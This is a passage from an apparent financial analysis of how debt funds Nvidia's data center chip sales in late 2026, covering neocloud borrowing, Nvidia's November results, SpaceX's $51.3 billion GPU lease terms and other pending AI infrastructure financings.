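The table also depends on Nvidia counting Oracle as a hyperscale customer, which it probably does, because Oracle runs a large public cloud. If Nvidia puts Oracle in the other group, the third row includes some of Oracle's spending, and the range drops to 14% to 29%.

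A reasonable single guess is a little over a quarter. That is about $30 billion of sales a quarter.

Loans secured directly on chips would suggest a lower figure. Chicago Booth's *Money turning into pixels* estimates that specialist computing companies have borrowed a total of about $35 billion against GPUs and other assets. If loans covered 70% of the equipment's price, the companies would have bought $50 billion of equipment. Even if they had bought it all within Nvidia's current fiscal year, it would equal only about 13% of Nvidia's data center sales for the year, and the borrowing goes back to 2023.

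But secured loans are only part of what neoclouds borrow, and most of the growth in CoreWeave's debt in 2026 came from other sources. According to Chicago Booth, nobody can reliably measure vendor financing and guarantees, including Nvidia's support for its buyers. The $35 billion figure is therefore more useful as a reason to doubt the top of the range than as an estimate.

Totals for all AI debt, by contrast, overstate borrowing for Nvidia chips. 董 reports that Adam Crook, a credit strategist at Goldman Sachs, counted more than $575 billion of AI debt by early October, only 40% of it issued by hyperscalers. The other $345 billion is about four times the roughly $88 billion that Nvidia sold to its entire second group in the two latest quarters. Most of that money must have gone into buildings, power, custom chips and other uses.

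Nvidia's exposure looks larger if it includes all revenue that came from borrowed money, even from buyers that didn't need to borrow. If hyperscalers other than Oracle paid for 30% of their chips with bonds, in line with Morgan Stanley's figure for 2026, that adds about $12 billion to $14 billion. Borrowed money would then have funded 30% to 51% of Nvidia's data center sales. This wider range is a good measure of the bond market's role in chip purchases, but it overstates what Nvidia would lose if borrowing became harder, because Microsoft would still buy.

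### If a borrower gives up its order

If lenders became so cautious that the buyers in the table had to halve their purchases, Nvidia would at first lose between $9 billion and $21 billion of orders a quarter. The eventual loss would depend on how many of those chips other buyers took.

| Share of lost orders that others take | Lost sales, low estimate | Lost sales, high estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $1.8bn (2% of data center sales) | $4.3bn (4%) |
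| 50% | $4.6bn (4%) | $10.8bn (10%) |
| 20% | $7.3bn (7%) | $17.2bn (16%) |

The claim that debt props up demand therefore applies mostly to the left-hand column. If a neocloud loses its loan while other buyers are waiting for chips, the next buyer takes its place, but if no one is waiting, Nvidia loses the order.

Some of the neoclouds' customers have the money to be that next buyer. If CoreWeave couldn't finance the chips for its contract with Meta, Meta would still want the computing power and could buy the chips itself. Meta's data center might open later, which could delay Nvidia's sale by a few quarters.

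AI labs' revenue from their own customers is better evidence of demand than the neoclouds' backlogs, which show only what customers have promised to pay. EconoTimes, citing Anthropic's share sale filing, reports that the company had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.9 billion, or 55 cents per dollar of revenue, on computing and infrastructure. At least one of the largest users could therefore pay its computing bill without new investors, though it has other costs and its commitments are growing. SpaceX's $7.6 billion of quarterly AI revenue is weaker evidence, because some of it presumably comes from Anthropic's payments for computing.

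OpenAI's finances are less reassuring. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion to last until a share sale that it now expects in 2027. If a neocloud loses its loan because OpenAI might not pay, another company may take the chips, but only if it has a different customer for them.

Whoever takes over the order also needs a data center with enough power to run the chips. Morgan Stanley estimates that US data center developers could be 32 gigawatts short of power by 2028. That much power would run $1.6 trillion to $1.9 trillion of Nvidia chips, at $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt. This is more than two years of sales, even at the level Morgan Stanley expects for 2027. GE Vernova, a big maker of gas turbines, is sold out until 2029. A power shortage could therefore hold back Nvidia's sales even if its buyers can borrow.

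The power shortage makes a failed neocloud's site valuable. Feeley (2026), in *Are the Neoclouds Done?*, argues that lenders to failed neoclouds will recover their money mainly from powered sites and grid connections, which companies with investment-grade ratings will buy at a discount. The effect on Nvidia's sales depends largely on how many GPUs the neocloud had already installed. A buyer that takes over an empty powered building will probably fill it with new chips. If the building is already full of GPUs, the buyer gets those cheaply too and needs fewer new ones.

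A late site has a different effect. When Oracle's projects in New Mexico and Wisconsin ran into trouble, Oracle and other buyers still had other data centers that could use the chips, so Nvidia could send them there and supply the late sites afterwards. That works as long as finished sites are waiting for chips. If many sites are late at once, chips start to pile up, and even a customer with plenty of cash has no reason to take an extra delivery.

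Chips and their components were probably still scarce in 2026. Owners of older GPUs could charge more for them in the spring, and Morgan Stanley called memory chips a key bottleneck in October. But it expected memory prices to rise more slowly from the end of the year as suppliers added capacity.

Nvidia has been preparing for far more supply, raising its commitments to suppliers from $279 billion in July to $390 billion in October. If all of that went into products sold at a gross margin of about 71.5%, they would bring in almost $1.4 trillion, or two years of sales at the level Morgan Stanley forecasts for 2027. Nvidia wouldn't commit to so much without strong signs of demand. But if supply grows as Nvidia expects and demand falls short, the queue for its chips will disappear and Nvidia will be left with surplus parts.

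The effect on chip demand also depends on why lenders pull back. In October they seemed mainly worried about how much AI debt they already held and about the weakest borrowers. US corporate bond sales had passed their pandemic-era record by the end of the month (Ehsan, 2026, *AI Is Pushing Corporate Bond Sales to an All-Time Record*), so strong companies could still raise money to buy chips that weak ones gave up. If lenders instead pulled back because AI labs' revenue had disappointed, the hyperscalers would have the same doubts and be cutting their own orders.

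On this evidence, other buyers would probably have taken well over half of the orders that neoclouds gave up in late 2026. In that case, a few percent of Nvidia's data center sales would have depended on debt, rather than the full 17% to 40%. Other buyers would probably take a smaller share of such orders by late 2027, because more chips and memory should be available and the hyperscalers themselves will need to borrow more.

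Even if other buyers took every order, Nvidia's sales would depend more on a few very large customers that can negotiate lower prices and that design their own chips. This helps explain why Nvidia has become what The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* calls "something of a central bank" for smaller buyers.

### Nvidia's November results

Nvidia's report of 17 November showed no damage from the credit scare. Revenue rose 20% from the previous quarter to $115.8 billion, and operating income rose 22% to $77.5 billion. Sales to the group that includes the neoclouds rose from roughly $40 billion to $47.5 billion.

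These figures are weak evidence about the effects of tighter credit, however, because the quarter ended on 25 October, less than two weeks after the heavy selling of CoreWeave's bonds began. Neoclouds had arranged the money for most of those chips months earlier. CoreWeave, for instance, entered the quarter with large loans agreed but not yet drawn. If a neocloud failed to get a loan in October, the lost order would more likely reduce Nvidia's sales in 2027.

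The forecast for the next quarter is more informative. Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion, give or take 3%, with no sales of data center computing chips to China. That would raise weekly revenue by only about 4%, from $8.9 billion to $9.3 billion. Total revenue would grow 12%, but mostly because the quarter has 14 weeks instead of the usual 13. At the top of Nvidia's range, weekly revenue would rise 7%, still far below the 20% rise in the October quarter.

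Companies tend to forecast cautiously, so growth may exceed their forecasts. If growth is slower, the cause could be a shortage of parts or finished sites rather than buyers running out of money.

Nvidia also expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8% to between 71% and 72%, which would reduce its profit by about $4 billion on $130 billion of sales. Discounts to replace lost customers could cause a fall like this, but so could paying more for memory or starting production of a new and complicated product, and Nvidia was doing both.

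CoreWeave, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Nebius were already receiving Nvidia's new product, the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs. Three of the five depend on outside money to pay for their chips, and they were still taking deliveries a month after the sell-off.

Nvidia's shares fell about 13% after the results, according to AiSeek's *NVIDIA posts record $115.8 billion in revenue* (2026). Investors may have worried about how Nvidia's customers would pay, but they had other reasons to sell, since Huang had just resigned and the Securities and Exchange Commission was investigating the company's accounting.

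## November and December 2026: the SpaceX lease and the deals still waiting

SpaceX was seeking chip financing in the same weeks as CoreWeave. On 20 November Apollo and Goldman Sachs priced about $44 billion of notes to buy GPUs and related equipment for SpaceX, after strong demand let them increase the amount, according to Reuters' *Apollo, Goldman lead $44 billion SpaceX GPU debt financing* (2026). Two weeks later SpaceX filed the terms of the lease whose payments will repay the notes. Investors were relying mainly on SpaceX's own promise to pay, because its largest computing customers can leave on 90 days' notice.

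### Cash, debt and losses

Before its share sale in June, SpaceX was losing $4.28 billion a quarter overall, despite a profitable rocket and satellite business, according to Barchart's *The 180-Day Lease Holding Up SpaceX's $2 Trillion IPO*. It then sold $25 billion of investment-grade bonds. SpaceX planned to use most of the money to repay a bridge loan of roughly $20 billion, The Business Times' *SpaceX bankers kick off marketing for debut high-grade bond sale* (2026) reported. Skeptics doubted that a company burning through so much cash belonged among high-grade borrowers, according to The Business Times' *‘A lot of leeway’* (2026).

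SpaceX's cash grew from $24.7 billion at the end of 2025 to $51.3 billion at the end of September, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026). With the short-term securities that Moadel included, it had $89.9 billion, more than twice its debt.

About a third of that debt already came from chips. A SpaceX subsidiary leases AI hardware from Valor, and accounting rules treat the lease as borrowing. Cape Fear Advisors found that the balance grew from $4.5 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion in June. Together with the $25 billion of bonds, it accounted for nearly all of the $38.4 billion SpaceX owed at the time.

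SpaceX paid $327 million of interest on the Valor financing in the second quarter, an annual rate of at least 9.8%, compared with an effective rate of about 6% on its June bonds. The Valor rate is presumably higher partly because Valor's investors put in equity and expect to earn more than a lender would. Valor's founder, Antonio Gracias, is also a SpaceX director, so the rate may not be what an unrelated investor would have charged.

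### Anthropic and Google as tenants

SpaceX's AI business, which sells computing power, the Grok model and the coding tool Cursor, brought in $7.56 billion in the September quarter, or 52% of the company's revenue. Anthropic has agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for computing power through May 2029. If Anthropic paid the full price all quarter, it supplied about half of the AI revenue. Google's contract, for $920 million a month, runs from October 2026 to June 2029, so revenue from it will first appear in the December quarter.

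At those prices the two contracts are worth about $75 billion over their full terms, but either side can end the Anthropic agreement on 90 days' notice after the first three months, and Google's contract includes a similar right from January 2027. From then on, the two customers are committed to paying only about $6.5 billion at any one time.

Musk described the Anthropic deal in May as a 180-day lease, which roughly matches three fixed months followed by 90 days' notice. SpaceX told the Securities and Exchange Commission's staff that it had negotiated for the termination clause, which lets it take the computers back if it needs them for Grok. Sridhar Tayur, a professor of operations management quoted by Fortune (2026), warned that the customers could use the same clause to leave if they found cheaper capacity.

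SpaceX's lenders therefore can't rely on Anthropic the way CoreWeave's lenders rely on Meta, no matter how creditworthy Anthropic becomes. SpaceX can use the machines itself to train Grok, which gives its lenders some reassurance, but that use doesn't generate rental income.

### From $40 billion to $51.3 billion

In early October the Financial Times reported a plan for about $10 billion of bank loans and $30 billion of investment-grade debt, led by Apollo and due to close in 2027. On 24 October SpaceX signed a commitment letter for a lease instead. The final lease, signed on 1 December, is larger and gives investors more protection. The table draws on secwatch.observer's *SpaceX commits to ~$40B GPU finance lease with Apollo-managed entity* (2026) and Second Order by TKN's *SpaceX signs to rent up to $51.3 billion of GPUs* (2026).

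| | October commitment | December lease |
|---|---|---|
| Principal to repay through rent | About $40bn | Up to $43.6bn |
| Paid by SpaceX before each purchase | Nothing | 15% of the cost, up to $7.7bn |
| Principal repaid each quarter | One-twentieth | One-nineteenth |
| Interest rate | Not yet set | About 8.28% on average, fixed |
| Length of each tranche's lease | 5 to 5¼ years | About 5 years |

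The money moves in this order:

1. Investors buy the notes and so lend to a company that an Apollo affiliate manages.
2. SpaceX pays that company 15% of the cost of a batch of equipment, called a tranche.
3. The Apollo-managed company buys the tranche, using the notes for the other 85%, and the manufacturers get their money.
4. The equipment goes to data centers that SpaceX chooses, and the lease on that tranche begins.
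5. SpaceX pays rent every quarter, which the company uses to repay the noteholders.
6. After the last payment, SpaceX can buy the equipment for a nominal sum.

The $51.3 billion is the most that the Apollo-managed company will spend on equipment. SpaceX's 15% is $7.7 billion, leaving $43.6 billion to finance, close to the $44 billion of notes. October's $40 billion was the principal SpaceX then expected to repay. If that was also the full cost of the equipment, the plan has grown by $11.3 billion, and SpaceX is covering about two-thirds of the increase with its own cash.

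The $47 billion figure for equipment probably combines October's principal with December's terms, since a 15% payment would leave $40 billion to finance. The $32 billion figure matches none of the amounts in the lease and may refer to the senior notes alone.

Almost all the outside money seems to be debt. In the VCI purchase in February, Valor's equity stood to take the first losses. In this deal, SpaceX's 15% would take them, followed by the subordinated, or junior, notes. Cutting out the equity investors helps explain how SpaceX could pay 8.28% on this lease, compared with nearly 10% on Valor's.

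SpaceX could have paid for this equipment with the cash and securities it held in September. But S&P expects it to spend $495 billion on capital projects from 2026 through 2028, about half of it discretionary. The lease covers about a tenth of that spending and leaves most of SpaceX's cash free for things that are harder to borrow against than GPUs.

### The quarterly payment

Suppose the Apollo-managed company buys all the equipment, every tranche starts on the same day, and SpaceX pays 8.28% a year on whatever principal is outstanding. The first full quarterly payment would be:

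principal: $43.6bn / 19 = $2.3bn

interest: $43.6bn × 8.28% / 4 = $0.9bn

The total is about $3.2 billion. Interest falls as SpaceX repays the principal, so the tenth payment would be $2.8 billion and the last about $2.3 billion. Over the whole lease SpaceX would pay about $9 billion of interest, bringing its total cost, including the 15%, to roughly $60 billion.

The tranches will start at different times as the chips arrive in the first half of 2027. SpaceX will have repaid part of the early tranches before the last one begins, so the largest payment should be a little below $3.2 billion.

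That payment equals 42% of SpaceX's AI revenue in the September quarter, before the cost of power, buildings and staff. The new chips should bring in more revenue, but perhaps not enough to cover their cost at first. At the $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt that 董 reported, the lease would pay for around 0.9 gigawatts of computing. At the price OpenAI agreed to pay Oracle, that capacity would earn about $12 billion a year, compared with $12.5 billion in rent for the first year. SpaceX presumably expects the newer Vera Rubin chips to earn more than that, or values what they will do for Grok.

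SpaceX also has to find somewhere to run the new chips. It has built quickly before, going from 0.6 gigawatts of installed computing to 1.7 in the year to the end of September. But the December filing doesn't name the data centers for these chips. Rent on a tranche begins around delivery, so if all the chips arrived and then waited three months for power, SpaceX would owe about $3.2 billion in rent while earning no revenue from them.

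Late delivery of the chips would do less harm, because the 15% payments and the rent would also start later. That may matter because Nvidia was reviewing some shipments of controlled products in Taiwan in early December, according to a Taipei Times report that Second Order by TKN cites. The report does not link the review to SpaceX's order.

The filing doesn't specify how SpaceX will account for the lease, but the company's annual report should. Under US rules, a lease with a nominal purchase price at the end normally goes on the balance sheet much like a loan. Counting the full $43.6 billion as debt would raise SpaceX's total from about $38 billion to $82 billion.

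### If SpaceX stops paying

The noteholders could recover money from the equipment and from a claim on SpaceX for the unpaid balance. The lease contains customary events of default, so the Apollo-managed company wouldn't have to wait five years to act on a missed payment.

The equipment alone might not cover what SpaceX would owe. The next table compares the amount owed per $100 of equipment under the October and December terms with the chips' value at the two rates of decline used earlier for CoreWeave's loans.

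| Time since purchase | Owed, October terms | Owed, December terms | Chips losing 35% a year | Chips losing 45% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $80 | $67 | $65 | $55 |
| 2 years | $60 | $49 | $42 | $30 |
| 3 years | $40 | $31 | $27 | $17 |
| 4 years | $20 | $13 | $18 | $9 |

The December terms help a lot, but even at the milder decline the chips are worth less than the debt after one, two and three years. If SpaceX defaulted after two years, selling the chips would repay about 86 cents of each dollar owed at the milder decline, or 61 cents at the steeper one. In the earlier example, which had a 70% advance rate, the chips stayed worth at least as much as the SPV's debt at the milder decline. So SpaceX's investors accepted weaker collateral than a typical lender to CoreWeave, which only makes sense if they trust SpaceX to pay.

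With the milder decline, the shortfall on the full $43.6 billion would be $3.6 billion after two years. The Apollo-managed company could claim that amount from SpaceX, probably with the same priority as SpaceX's ordinary bondholders. The limit on a landlord's claim for future rent could hurt the owners of CoreWeave's data centers, but it applies to real estate, not equipment.

If SpaceX went bankrupt, a US court would probably treat this lease as a secured loan, because SpaceX can buy the equipment for almost nothing when the lease ends. SpaceX could then keep using the chips while the court sorted out the debts, as long as it compensated the lenders for the chips' loss of value. That could suit the lenders, because the chips would stay installed and running in buildings that SpaceX controls.

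SpaceX might also have combined with Tesla by then, a possibility its September report lists among the uncertainties it faces. A merger could add cash flow to pay the rent, or new debts that would have to be paid from the same cash.

### Why investors bought the notes

SpaceX had an investment-grade rating from all three agencies, a lot of cash and $7.7 billion of its own money to put in first. CoreWeave could contribute some cash but had none of these advantages, and even its 2026 loans with a parent guarantee carried effective rates of 9% to 11%. The anchor investors' early commitments also left the banks with less to sell.

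SpaceX will pay 8.28%, only five months after selling bonds at an effective rate of about 6%. On $43.6 billion, the difference is about $1 billion in the first year. Some of the increase comes from higher Treasury yields and the subordinated notes, but lenders had also become more demanding about AI debt generally. CoreWeave's new loan backed by Meta's contract carries a rate of 3 percentage points over SOFR, up from 2.25 in March. SpaceX could still raise a huge sum in a nervous market, but at a rate close to the highest that Oracle paid on its November notes.

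Hoffman (2026), in *SpaceX looks to $40 billion debt raise to buy chips*, placed SpaceX between mature companies such as Google and Meta and start-ups such as OpenAI. SpaceX is closer to the mature companies in its credit rating and to the start-ups in its need for growth.

The rating agencies are assuming much of that growth. In June, Fitch forecast that SpaceX's debt would be about 1.9 times its yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization (EBITDA) in 2027. Fitch might downgrade the company if the ratio stayed above 2.5. Cape Fear Advisors calculated in October that this limit left room for only $12.1 billion of new debt. To work out what earnings Fitch expected, it assumed that debt would stay at its June level.

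The assumption now looks wrong, because Fitch said after the October announcement that its forecast had already included the computing capacity. But that means the forecast relies on a large rise in earnings. If SpaceX ends 2027 with about $75 billion of debt, after some repayments on the lease, a debt-to-earnings ratio of 1.9 requires earnings of nearly $40 billion, up from an annual rate of about $14 billion in the second quarter of 2026.

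S&P views the debt more favorably because it subtracts cash, and by that measure SpaceX had no net debt in June. SpaceX has also committed to sell shares if its debt approaches three times its earnings. This protects lenders only while investors are willing to buy the shares.

Both agencies counted SpaceX's ability to cut its spending in its favor. A signed lease reduces that flexibility, because to leave early SpaceX would have to pay the whole outstanding balance plus a make-whole payment, which compensates lenders for the interest they would lose.

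### Whether Nvidia supports the lease

The filings leave open whether Nvidia is guaranteeing the financing. The December filing doesn't name Nvidia, although Apollo and Goldman said the notes would pay for its Vera Rubin chips. Nvidia owns SpaceX shares, and some of the lenders are also involved in its planned $500 billion platform, but neither fact amounts to a guarantee. Cape Fear Advisors' 5 December account leaves unclear whether the lease is part of that platform.

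The terms suggest that the deal didn't need the support Nvidia has reportedly offered elsewhere. SpaceX has to repay the full cost of the chips before it gets them for a nominal sum, so a residual value guarantee would matter only if SpaceX defaulted. Because the chips provide so little protection, investors might still have liked a guarantee and could have accepted a lower rate in return.

### Core Scientific and Fermi

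Core Scientific, a former bitcoin miner that rents data centers to CoreWeave, also borrowed around this time, but for only 364 days. It drew $925 million of a bridge loan at 3.5 percentage points over SOFR. The margin rises in three steps to 4.75 points, which would add $11.6 million to annual interest if the company still owed the full $925 million.

The loan's other terms help the bridge lenders get repaid quickly. Core Scientific must repay them first with any money from new shares, new debt or asset sales, and with any fee a tenant pays to end its lease early. It can draw another $200 million only while its market value is at least $3 billion. In a sell-off like October's, it could lose access to that money just when it would be hardest to replace.

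The starting margin is lower than CoreWeave paid on its guaranteed loans, even though both have a parent guarantee. The shorter term probably explains much of the difference. A lender who expects repayment within a year is less exposed to an AI slump in 2029, provided someone else will refinance the loan in 2027.

Fermi, which is developing the Project Matador power and data center campus in Texas, borrowed at much higher rates than SpaceX. Its turbine and equipment loans carry effective rates of 12.3% to 16.9%. At 16.9%, $1 billion of debt would cost $86 million more in its first year than at SpaceX's rate.

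Fermi's lenders are charging for the risk that it will default. Their collateral ought to be better than that of anyone lending against GPUs, because gas turbines can run for decades and are hard to come by. But Fermi's campus has no committed tenant, only a non-binding letter of intent, and the company has no other business to repay the loans from, while SpaceX sells rocket launches and satellite internet. If Fermi does default, its lenders may well recover their money from the turbines.

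### The deals still waiting

Several other financings had yet to close or pay out by 5 December.

| Deal | Amount | Still outstanding |
|---|---|---|
| ZanKore's loan, Indonesia | $3.1bn | Buyers for the loan, and final terms for Nvidia's promise to take unsold capacity |
| Nvidia's money for Nscale | $1bn | Confirmation of a payment due around 16 November |
| SB Energy's power plants | | A signed government funding agreement |
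| Fermi's Project Matador | | A binding contract with a tenant |
| Rest of Core Scientific's bridge loan | $200m | A market value of at least $3bn at each draw |

Banks underwrote ZanKore's loan in September, committing to provide the money and find other lenders to share it, but they missed their October target for selling it on. Nvidia offered to take computing capacity that ZanKore can't sell, but the two companies hadn't finished the terms. A prospective lender would want to know how much capacity the offer covers, for how long and at what price, because Nvidia's payments may be the main source of repayment if ZanKore has no paying customers.

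CoreWeave's bonds were falling while the banks were trying to sell the loan, which made the sale harder. The banks can wait for Nvidia or offer a discount, and each cent on the dollar they take off the price would cost them or ZanKore $31 million.

Nvidia's planned $1 billion for Nscale may have arrived without an announcement, since Nscale is a private company. If it hasn't, Nscale has an immediate problem despite its $103 billion of contracts, because its planned share sale is also in doubt. At a 70% advance rate, $1 billion of equity would support about $3.3 billion of purchases. That would get some sites running, but Nscale would need many times more to fulfill all its contracts.

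SB Energy's plants are presumably meant to power the Ohio campus that OpenAI will rent with Nvidia's guarantee. That guarantee generally doesn't start until the leases do, so it doesn't protect whoever pays for the plants. A government agreement also has to come first.

Cape Fear Advisors concludes that the deals that closed relied on a company's existing finances or a signed contract, while those still waiting rely on promises or approvals that haven't arrived. This is partly true by definition, because a deal with unmet conditions can't have closed. Fermi is also an exception, since it borrowed against its turbines without a tenant. Lenders were still willing to finance an unfinished plan in late 2026, but some of them wanted nearly 17% a year.
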